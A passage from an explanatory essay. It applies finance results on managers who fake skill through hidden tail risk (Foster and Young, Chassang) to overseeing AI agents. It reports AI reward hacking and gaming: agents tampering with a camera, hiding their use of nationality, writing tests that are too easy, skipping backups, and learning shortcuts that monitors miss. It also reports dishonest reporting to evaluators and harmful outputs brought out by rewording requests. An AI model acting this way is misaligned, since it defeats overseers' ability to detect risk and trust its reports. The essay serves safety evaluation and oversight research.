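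Now suppose the client plans to withdraw as soon as *C* reaches 20. No rule about when to stop can turn a fair game into a favorable one, so on average she ends up with at most $1. If *P* is the chance that *C* ever reaches 20, those cases alone contribute at least 20*P* to the average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

20*P* ≤ 1

and *P* is at most 5%. In general, the chance that *C* ever reaches 1/*p* is at most *p*. This is the maximal inequality for nonnegative martingales, also known as Ville's inequality.

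The test accepts a manager as skilled, at the 5% significance level, once the fund has grown twentyfold relative to the benchmark. The test is valid whatever the manager trades and whether or not the crash has happened yet, because the unskilled manager's average growth of 1 relative to the benchmark already includes the crash. Foster and Young's mimic can reach 20 with a probability of exactly 5%, so a test that uses only returns and has a lower threshold would accept some mimics more than 5% of the time.

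The test is slow. A manager who beats the benchmark by 3% every year needs ln 20/ln 1.03, or about 101 years, to pass it. At 10% a year, passing takes about 31 years.

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) applies a related test to an invented "Piggyback Fund". The fund holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by taking an options position that will bankrupt it if the options are exercised. The usual t-test, which compares the average excess return with its variability, gave a p-value below 0.00001, which would seem to rule out luck. The paper's compounding test gave 0.14. For Berkshire Hathaway's shares from 1976 to 2010, the same test gave 0.013, and a more powerful version gave 0.00095. But Foster and colleagues had picked Berkshire because of its record, and correcting for choosing the best of 500 stocks raised 0.00095 to 0.475. A developer who trains many agents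 and keeps the one with the best record should make the same correction.

Their test uses only the fund's final value on a date fixed beforehand. Foster, Stine and Young (2008), in *A Martingale Test for Alpha*, had used the maximal inequality, which is based on the highest value the fund reached. Using the highest value is safe when an investor compares a fund with a benchmark, but not when she first adjusts the returns for the fund's average exposure to the market. For example, a fund could have doubled its exposure to American shares from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bet against them just as heavily until 2010. Its average exposure would be zero, so the adjustment would change nothing, and the fund would have grown 226-fold by 1968 without any skill.

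### Why a cap on losses speeds up the test

Foster and Young describe their test as conservative but report that it loses little power, the chance of recognizing real skill, at high levels of significance. This claim is easier to understand when a manager's returns vary from year to year, because the t-test then also needs a long record. The next table uses formulas from Foster and colleagues to show how long a manager with an average excess return of 3% and a volatility of 10% a year needs for an even chance of passing.

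| Level of significance | t-test | Compounding test with the best leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 years | 67 years |
| 1% | 60 years | 102 years |
| 0.1% | 106 years | 154 years |

The gap narrows in proportion as the standard gets stricter. Foster and colleagues put the largest possible loss of power at under 30 percentage points for the 1% level. (*False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), which discusses similar tests of traders, likewise accepts that conventional tests often detect more when their assumptions are true.)

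The compounding test does this well only with leverage, which means calculating what the fund would have grown to if the investor had borrowed to buy more of it. In this example the best leverage is three. But leverage also multiplies losses, and the inequality fails if *C* can drop below zero. With a leverage of three, this means the fund must never lose more than a third of its value in one period. For Berkshire, Foster and colleagues could insure against such a loss cheaply with options. They could not leverage the Piggyback Fund at all, because there was no way to insure its returns.

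A cap on losses limits the damage and makes a good record more informative. If a fund could not lose more than 20% against the benchmark in any year, an investor could use a leverage of five. A sure 3% a year would then count as 15%, and the manager would pass the test in about 21 years instead of 101.

Similar tests already work on AI agents. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) had language models suggest investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks. A fixed statistical procedure, which the models could not alter, bet a little imaginary capital each day on each factor's ranking being right, using only market data from after the factor was submitted. It admitted a factor once this capital had grown enough, and required more growth when there were more candidates. In runs of seven to ten years on Chinese shares, the procedure admitted about 12 factors that fell short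 of the required edge, while looser tests admitted 37 to 78. However, a good factor had to wait about 500 trading days, and the resulting portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than one built without the test.

The wait is this short partly because the daily score is a correlation between −1 and 1, so no single day can wipe out the capital. But the bound also hides the size of losses, much as clipping does, so a factor could rank stocks correctly on most days, lose heavily in a crash, and still pass.

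### Chassang's calibrated contract

If proof of skill takes decades, the principal needs a way to use the agent before then. In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material*, Chassang (2013) extends and simulates a contract that adjusts both the agent's pay and how much of the money the agent manages.

The starting point is a linear benchmark. In each period the agent would receive

α(*w*ₜ − *w*⁰ₜ)

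where *w*ₜ is what the principal's wealth would be under the agent's chosen positions, *w*⁰ₜ is what it would be under a default investment, and α is the agent's share, say 15%. The agent would have to pay 15% of any shortfall, so it could not profit from fair gambles. Limited liability rules this contract out, but the principal can imitate it by keeping track of two regrets:

- *R*₁ is the amount by which the agent has been overpaid so far, compared with a share α of the gains and losses it has actually produced.
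- *R*₂ is the gain the principal has missed by not entrusting everything to the agent, measured over whichever stretch up to now makes it largest.

The share of the money that the agent manages in the next period is

λ = α*R*₂/(*R*₁ + α*R*₂)

with negative regrets counted as zero. If the agent is not overpaid, it receives its usual share of any gain. If it is, it receives nothing until it has made up the difference.

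Suppose an agent managing the whole amount gains $1 million, collects $150,000, and then loses $600,000. Its total gain is now $400,000. The benchmark payment for that gain would have been $60,000, so *R*₁ is $90,000. The principal has not missed any gains, so *R*₂ is zero and the agent's share of the money falls to zero. The agent continues to choose positions on paper. If those would have gained $200,000 in the next period, *R*₂ becomes $200,000, and the agent gets back a quarter of the money to manage (30,000/120,000). After another period with the same gain on paper, its share rises to 39%.

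The formula for λ keeps both regrets small. Picture them as the two sides of a right triangle, with *R*₂ scaled by α. The formula ensures that each period's change is at right angles to the hypotenuse. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the hypotenuse then grows by at most a fixed amount per period, so after *N* periods its length is at most

α*wd*√*N*

where *w* is the sum under management and *d* is the largest fraction of it that one period can gain or lose. The total error grows with the square root of time, so the error per period shrinks toward zero.

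High-water marks change a manager's pay but leave the manager in charge of all the money. In one of Chassang's simulations, the agent's choices would have lost about 100 units between day 400 and day 1,000. The calibrated contract cut the share of money the agent controlled so sharply that the principal lost only about 30. The agent could then pay for information that would improve its next 1,000 days. This was worthwhile under the calibrated contract but not under the high-water mark, because the agent was too far below its old peak. The calibrated contract requires a larger reward share when the relationship is shorter. A 15% share under a linear contract was enough to make the agent invest in information at the start, but the calibrated contract needed 30% over 1,000 days and 25% over 2,000.

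The contract also tolerates what Chassang calls accidents, periods in which the agent behaves as badly as possible because of faulty data, a bribe or irrationality. Over a long enough relationship, the principal does nearly as well as if it had used the default investment during every accident that lost money. This is attractive for AI agents, which can fail for reasons unrelated to incentives. But the protection comes from cutting the agent's share after losses begin, so if the whole disaster happens in one period, only the bound *d* limits the loss.

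### Keeping uninformed agents out

An agent that knows nothing might still sign a contract that never makes it pay for losses. To prevent this, Chassang adds an entry fee and a hurdle, a total gain that the agent must reach before it can collect rewards. The hurdle rises slightly faster than the square root of time, so an agent can't keep up with it for long by luck but can eventually clear it through steady skill.

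For example, suppose an agent can gain or lose at most $1 a day, and the hurdle after *T* days is 2√(*T* ln *T*), which is $166 after 1,000 days. An uninformed agent making fair bets has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being above the hurdle that day, while a skilled agent that averages 30 cents a day would typically have $300. The uninformed agent's expected rewards add up to a small sum even over an unlimited time, so a modest fee deters it. The skilled agent's rewards keep growing, so it will pay the fee unless it could earn just as much by investing that money privately.

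This seems to contradict Foster and Young's theorem, but the two results cover different situations. Their manager can lose the whole fund in one step, and investors judge the manager by returns over five or ten years. Chassang's principal knows *d*, sees the agent's positions and can decide how much money to put behind them. The guarantee is also a long-run one. The principal's guaranteed average return can fall short of the linear contract's by as much as

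3*d*/√*N*

per period. If one period can lose everything, *d* is 1, and getting this error down to 0.01 takes 90,000 periods. With one period per trading day, that is about 357 years. A mimic who fakes an extra 3% a year has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting that long, so the theorem does not rule out separating the two types by then.

The number of periods needed grows with the square of *d*. If the largest possible loss in a day is 10%, 900 trading days are enough, which is less than four years. If a trade could lose ten times the sum under management, nine million trading days would be needed. The same applies to the hurdle. If the whole fund is at risk every year, a manager who earns a guaranteed 3% on a fixed sum would need about 48,000 years to clear the hurdle in the example.

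### What a clean record says about an AI agent

The rule of three for disaster-free jobs is the same test as Foster and Young's. Suppose a skeptic says an agent's chance of disaster is at least *p* on every job. A bettor starts with $1, multiplies it by 1/(1 − *p*) after each clean job, and loses everything in a disaster. If the skeptic is right, the game is at best fair, so the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 takes about 3/*p* clean jobs, the same number as in the rule of three.

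The betting version lets the developer check the total after every job and stop at any time, and it doesn't require the jobs to be independent. But it disproves only the claim that the risk was at least *p* on every job so far.

Engineers who certify vehicles have studied how much of a safety record carries over to a new version or new conditions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a self-driving car whose first version had covered 69 million miles without a death. The assessors were 80% confident that a second version was at least as safe. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the second version still needed another 69 million miles to establish the same level of safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a vehicle has passed 200 test scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 scenarios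 passed in the old setting raises the assessors' confidence only from 84% to 90%, and more evidence from the old setting adds almost nothing.

Developers replace AI models far more often than manufacturers replace cars, so an agent's record may be out of date before it is long enough to show anything about rare disasters. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that current evidence must continue to justify an agent's authority, and that the problem is worse for agents that learn or modify themselves during deployment.

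### Ladders of permission

Aviation has a practical way to handle the shortage of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft may have made only about 1,000 test flights, although planes of its type may eventually make tens of millions. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of flights with a small fleet, and six months without a failure then supports a larger fleet for the next six. The argument also relies on prior confidence, based on how engineers built and checked the software, that it may have no faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of this method for self-driving cars.

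Several recent proposals would promote AI agents in a similar way. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It begins by observing, then writes drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring. To rise to one of the last two levels, it must meet these conditions:

1. People have corrected a smaller fraction of its recent work than they did three review periods earlier.
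2. That fraction is below a set limit.
3. Enough of its work passes an automatic quality check, if a reliable one exists.
4. A person has authorized the promotion.

If the correction rate rises too far, or the inputs become too unfamiliar, the system demotes the agent without waiting for approval. Taken literally, the first condition for promotion would exclude an agent that made no mistakes from the start, because its correction rate could not fall.

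The more serious problem for hidden tail risk is that a reviewer who sees a finished database job finds nothing to correct, whether or not the agent made a backup. An agent that skips every backup can therefore reach the highest level of authority. Weber and Taneja recognize that a low correction rate may only mean reviewers have stopped looking carefully, and they suggest planting occasional errors to check. This tests whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they know to look for a backup. The pilot study measured the quality of the system's answers and did not test whether the promotion rule prevented unsafe agents from gaining authority.

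Su's system also has a ladder of authority. An agent can run code and call paid services only if its reputation score is at least 0.8 and it has budget in reserve. A verified incident automatically reduces its authority. Automatic demotion works well against frequent, moderate failures, but a rare disaster triggers it only after the damage is done. A ladder can even make the disaster worse, because an agent that sells tail risk is likely to have the most authority just before the disaster happens.

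Other proposals pay more attention to what could go wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would grant standing permissions based on a reputation score only for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare, permissions would depend on the risk of the task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy and expects most agents to stay in the lowest three, where people can still supervise, interrupt and reverse what the agent does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable, because a person checks their work before it takes effect.

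### Limits on what an agent can destroy

A company can combine the agent's track record with a limit on the damage it could do. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $1 per job. After *n* clean jobs, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is 3/*n*, so the company could let the agent handle data worth up to *n*/3 dollars.

| Clean jobs so far | Upper bound on the disaster rate | Most valuable data the agent may touch |
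|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $1 million |

The limit in the last column protects the company even if the statistics behind the middle column are wrong. They could be, since the more valuable databases may differ from the ones in the record. An agent that has done 30,000 clean jobs can destroy at most $10,000 of data, or 33 cents per job. If every job is worth more than that to the company, and it sends the agent back to the lowest limit after any disaster, the company gains overall. The calculation doesn't use the probability of a disaster, so it holds even if the agent deliberately waits for the most damaging moment.

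The limit has to apply to the total value of everything the agent could destroy before anyone notices. If 1,000 copies share a flaw that the same event can trigger, a limit of $10,000 each allows a loss of $10 million. If corrupted tables go unnoticed for a month, the limit must apply to the whole month's work. Applying the limit also requires someone to know what the data is worth.

The limit must also hold regardless of what the agent or another model judges to be safe. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents, which tended to offer users a choice between constant permission requests and AI guardrails that users could not always control. If a guardrail fails to detect a missing backup, the agent has the same access it would have had without the guardrail. Su's budget is stricter because the agent cannot spend more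 than its balance, whatever its reputation.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) extends budgets from spending to risk. Before each action with outside effects, its system deducts a charge from a fixed reserve. If the charge is more than what remains, the system substitutes a safer action or refers the decision elsewhere. How well this contains hidden tail risk depends on how the charges are set. If the system based them on expected loss, it would need the probability of disaster, which nobody knows, and it might charge almost nothing for skipping a backup. Charging the largest possible loss would avoid this problem, but it would use up the reserve quickly and block a lot of useful work.

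The company can often lower the possible loss without taking away the agent's authority. For example, it can copy its databases every night to a system the agent has no permission to change. The agent can then work on the payroll from its first day, and if it skips a backup and destroys the data, the company loses at most a day's changes.

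## Judging the strategy instead of the outcome

Deferral, clawback and track-record tests can respond to tail risk only after it causes losses. In 2010 Foster and Young concluded that deferral and clawback will not stop managers from gaming their pay unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Someone with that information may be able to work out a fund's tail risk before a crash.

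### What disclosure adds

When Foster and Young revised their paper in September 2008, hedge funds had to give investors regular audited statements of gains and losses, but did not have to disclose their positions or strategies. An investor in Oz's fund would see a 15.5% gain in a good year, but not the 111 calls behind it. From the returns alone, she would need 29 years without a crash to rule out a 10% yearly chance of one at the usual 95% confidence level.

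If she could read the positions, she could do the calculation on the first day. The fund owes $111 million if the S&P 500 rises past a certain level, and the price of the calls implies a 10% chance of that, so the average cost is $11.1 million, exactly what the fund collected for the calls. She doesn't need a record of past crashes, because she can get the probability from the price of the calls.

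Disclosure helps less when the risk is in the trading rule, as in Lo's second imaginary fund, because an investor would need to know the rule as well as the holdings. In their March 2008 paper, Foster and Young expected transparency to reduce the problem without solving it, because it is very hard to design a risk measure that managers cannot defeat with derivatives. Managers also have an honest reason to keep a strategy secret, since competitors could copy it.

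A developer can read every command an AI agent issues, but the agent's policy is a neural network with up to billions of parameters, and nobody can read that like a list of holdings. No market prices the risk of changing a database without a backup either, so the developer has to find the risk another way.

### Approving a plan before the result is known

Suppose an engineer scores each of the database agent's plans before the agent carries it out. As before, skipping the backup gains 1 point per episode but loses 20,000 points once in 10,000 episodes. An engineer who knows these odds deducts 2 points for a missing backup, which is the average loss per episode. Skipping then earns −1 in every episode, even in a training run with no disasters. This replaces the rare loss with a regular deduction that is too small for clipping to affect.

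The engineer's estimate can be rough, because the deduction outweighs the time saved as long as she puts the chance of disaster above 1 in 20,000. If she thought it was 1 in 100,000, she would deduct only 0.2 points, and the agent would learn to skip backups.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method around this kind of approval. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that follow an action later. MONA ignores them, and at each step trains the agent to maximize only

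*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r*ᴵ the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. The overseer can be a person, a set of rules or another model.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward by combining steps that would not work separately. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on three tasks, the first two with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and the third in a small grid world.

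| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests were correct but too easy, and the programs did badly on better tests | Lower recorded reward, but better programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Decisions depended on nationality, although the summaries did not mention it | About the best score possible without using nationality |
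| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Interfered with the camera and collected the reward twice | Pushed in one box |

Both methods received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from whether training let later rewards influence earlier actions.

Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the original team's published data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of camera task episodes and the MONA agent cheated in none. The overseer in that comparison was perfect, so Heath tried replacing it with classifiers trained on examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so this agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

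Approval stops working if it depends on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the decisions again came to depend on nationality. Hidden tail risk would likewise return if the engineer scored each plan by trying it once on a copy of the database. Farquhar and colleagues also consider using a prediction market for approval, but warn that traders might correctly predict a high reward without revealing that the agent would earn it by cheating. Traders betting on the database agent's recorded score would favor skipping backups.

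MONA's short-sightedness is a drawback here. If a skipped backup leads to a loss several steps later, MONA does not count that loss against the decision to skip, even when the loss happens during training. All of the agent's caution has to come from the overseer. Skipping a backup is also a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that developers need other methods for reward hacking in one step. Only the approval half of the method therefore helps with this kind of tail risk, and only if the overseer understands the danger. An engineer who wrongly believes that the payroll table has a spare copy will approve a plan without a backup. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current plan look good to her.

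An overseer may reject good plans for the same reason. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. A database agent might similarly discover a faster way to protect data and lose points because the engineer had never seen it. Partly because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

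### Causing the rare event on purpose

The overseer can run a stress test, such as destroying the data in a copy of the system, instead of predicting what would happen. The test can supply a training reward and also measure how often the agent would cause a permanent loss, using far fewer trials than waiting for a disaster would require.

Suppose the agent skips the backup in 20% of jobs, and one change in 10,000 destroys data. The company then loses data for good in one job out of 50,000. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%, the developer would need to see about 100 losses, which takes 5 million ordinary jobs.

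In a stress test, the developer could instead make half of all changes destroy data. Failures would then be 5,000 times as common as in real use, and the developer can correct for this with a method called importance sampling:

estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of test jobs, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if job *x* ended in permanent loss and 0 otherwise. *p*(*x*) is the probability of that job's events in real use, and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the test. Each loss in the test counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a loss.

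In 900 test jobs, about 450 changes destroy data, about 90 of them with no backup. The estimate is 90 × 0.0002/900 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000, with a standard error of 10%. Reaching the same precision with ordinary jobs would take 5 million of them.

The correction depends on the real failure rate. If one change in 1,000 destroys data, the estimate is ten times too low. But the developer still learns that the agent works without a backup a fifth of the time, which may be all the developer needs to know.

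A more serious problem is that the test must include every possible kind of disaster. Suppose the agent also has a one in 50,000 chance of overwriting the company's old archives. A test that only makes database changes fail will never produce this, so *q* is zero and the formula leaves it out. The true rate of permanent loss is then about twice the estimate, and running more test jobs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

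### When the rare event is the model's own output

In the stress test, the rare event happened to the database. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula when the rare event is something the model itself writes.

They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample answers from this version, and a second model judges which ones are harmful. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the original had a one in a billion chance of writing an answer and the unsafe version had a one in a million chance, that answer counts as a thousandth.

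Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They also used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, and this matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

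The estimates also changed greatly when another model reworded the requests. In one case, the chance that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst of 25 rewordings, although the meaning was the same. A low estimate for one wording is therefore little evidence that the model is safe in use. The comparison with ordinary sampling also cannot confirm the smallest estimates, because 10,000 answers are far too few to check a probability of one in 8 million.

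The method needs access to the model's weights, and its results are only as reliable as the model that judges the answers. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies, without extended reasoning or tools. In principle, a developer could use it to estimate how often a usually careful agent skips a backup, if the judge recognized that a backup mattered, but it could not measure how often a change destroys data, because that depends on the database.

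### Forecasting from ordinary samples

Developers can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the prompts it will receive in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst case in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model will do something unwanted, which can be above zero even if it never does so in the test. They use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the larger number of prompts in deployment.

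Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the test results. In the following example, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by two-thirds.

| Number of prompts, *n* | Probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
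| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

So even if a developer's worst test prompts hardly ever caused the behavior, the developer should expect a deployment of 100,000 prompts to include a prompt that causes it about once in 60 attempts.

The main experiments used Claude models and prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

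The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling full answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases.

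Angell and colleagues combined such forecasts with their own estimates for each prompt. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same original requests.

All these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did and that the tail has a smooth shape. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. If one job in 50,000 involves an old type of database on which the agent always skips the backup, a test of 1,000 jobs has a 98% chance of including no such database. The forecast for 100,000 jobs might still put the worst-case risk at one in 60, even though the agent is certain to skip the backup on the old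 databases. Fitting a curve to ordinary delays failed to predict lost databases for the same reason.

A developer can also search for prompts that make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts have different errors, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### Asking the agent

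The agent may know more about the risks it takes than anyone who checks it. It may have noticed, for example, that the payroll table has no other copy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report such things honestly, even when people cannot check its answers.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest agent. Suppose a developer trains the database agent to say whether the company could restore a table if it were lost, and an evaluator grades every answer accurately. An honest agent would earn full reward, but so would one that had learned to give whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Later, the nightly backups of the payroll table stop and the evaluator doesn't notice. The honest agent would now say that the company couldn't restore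 the table, while the other would say that it could.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the agent's answers and the evaluator's best guess about the truth.
- The training method has no preference among agents that do equally well under all the training conditions.
- The evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that earns the highest possible reward will reproduce the evaluator's judgments, including the wrong ones.

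This is close to Foster and Young's argument, because the two agents have identical records until the evaluator is wrong. But their theorem on mimics gives the probability that an unskilled manager succeeds, while Friedl and colleagues show only that training may produce the dishonest agent. Real training methods might favor honest agents for reasons outside the model. Friedl and colleagues' theorem also does not cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings, which they suggest as a direction for research. But they assume that the agent and its developers describe the world in the same terms, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

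Many safety tests use a simpler measure, the model's answer about what it would do in a situation described in the prompt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that these answers poorly predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. A questionnaire gives a short description that highlights the important facts, and often a few answers to choose from. An agent has to find those facts among files and messages, choose among many more actions, and act over many steps. The paper cites experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents.

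They add that a few lapses can decide whether a system is safe. If an agent skips one backup in 100, a questionnaire about 50 different jobs has a 61% chance of missing the problem, even if every answer correctly predicts what the agent would do. Asking about backups also reminds the model of them, which an ordinary job may not do. It is hard to predict from such answers which unusual inputs will trigger bad behavior, and a single reply cannot reveal a plan that unfolds over weeks.

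Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. Most of it concerns deliberate misuse, and none of it measures how well questionnaires predict rare accidents. Even so, a developer has little reason to skip the stress test just because an agent says it will make backups.

### When penalties make risk harder to see

Penalizing dangerous shortcuts in training affects only those that somebody can detect. Suppose an agent takes an easily detected shortcut in 20% of jobs and an equally dangerous but less visible one in 1%, and both save time. The penalty soon eliminates the first. The second still earns more reward than careful work, so training makes it more common. If it spreads to 30% of jobs, the agent is more dangerous than before, even though the developer no longer detects a problem.

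Farquhar and colleagues warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning can make bad behavior harder to detect. They compare this to antibiotic resistance, in which a weak drug kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

Their loan experiment shows that rewarding outcomes can produce behavior a monitor misses, but not that penalizing the agent for mentioning an applicant's nationality caused that behavior. The ordinary agent used nationality and avoided the penalty by not mentioning it. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it before training.

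Heath suggests studying the problem in a simulated market, where a trading agent could reduce its measured risk while increasing its true exposure. This would test whether Foster and Young's worry about risk measures applies to a learning agent.

A developer can reduce the danger by keeping some checks out of the reward and using them only to decide whether to release a finished model. This helps less if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Suppose each new model has an 80% chance of taking a risk that the check detects, a 10% chance of taking one that it misses, and a 10% chance of being safe. A developer that trains one model and releases it only if it passes has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous one. If it retrains until a model passes, that chance rises to 50%.
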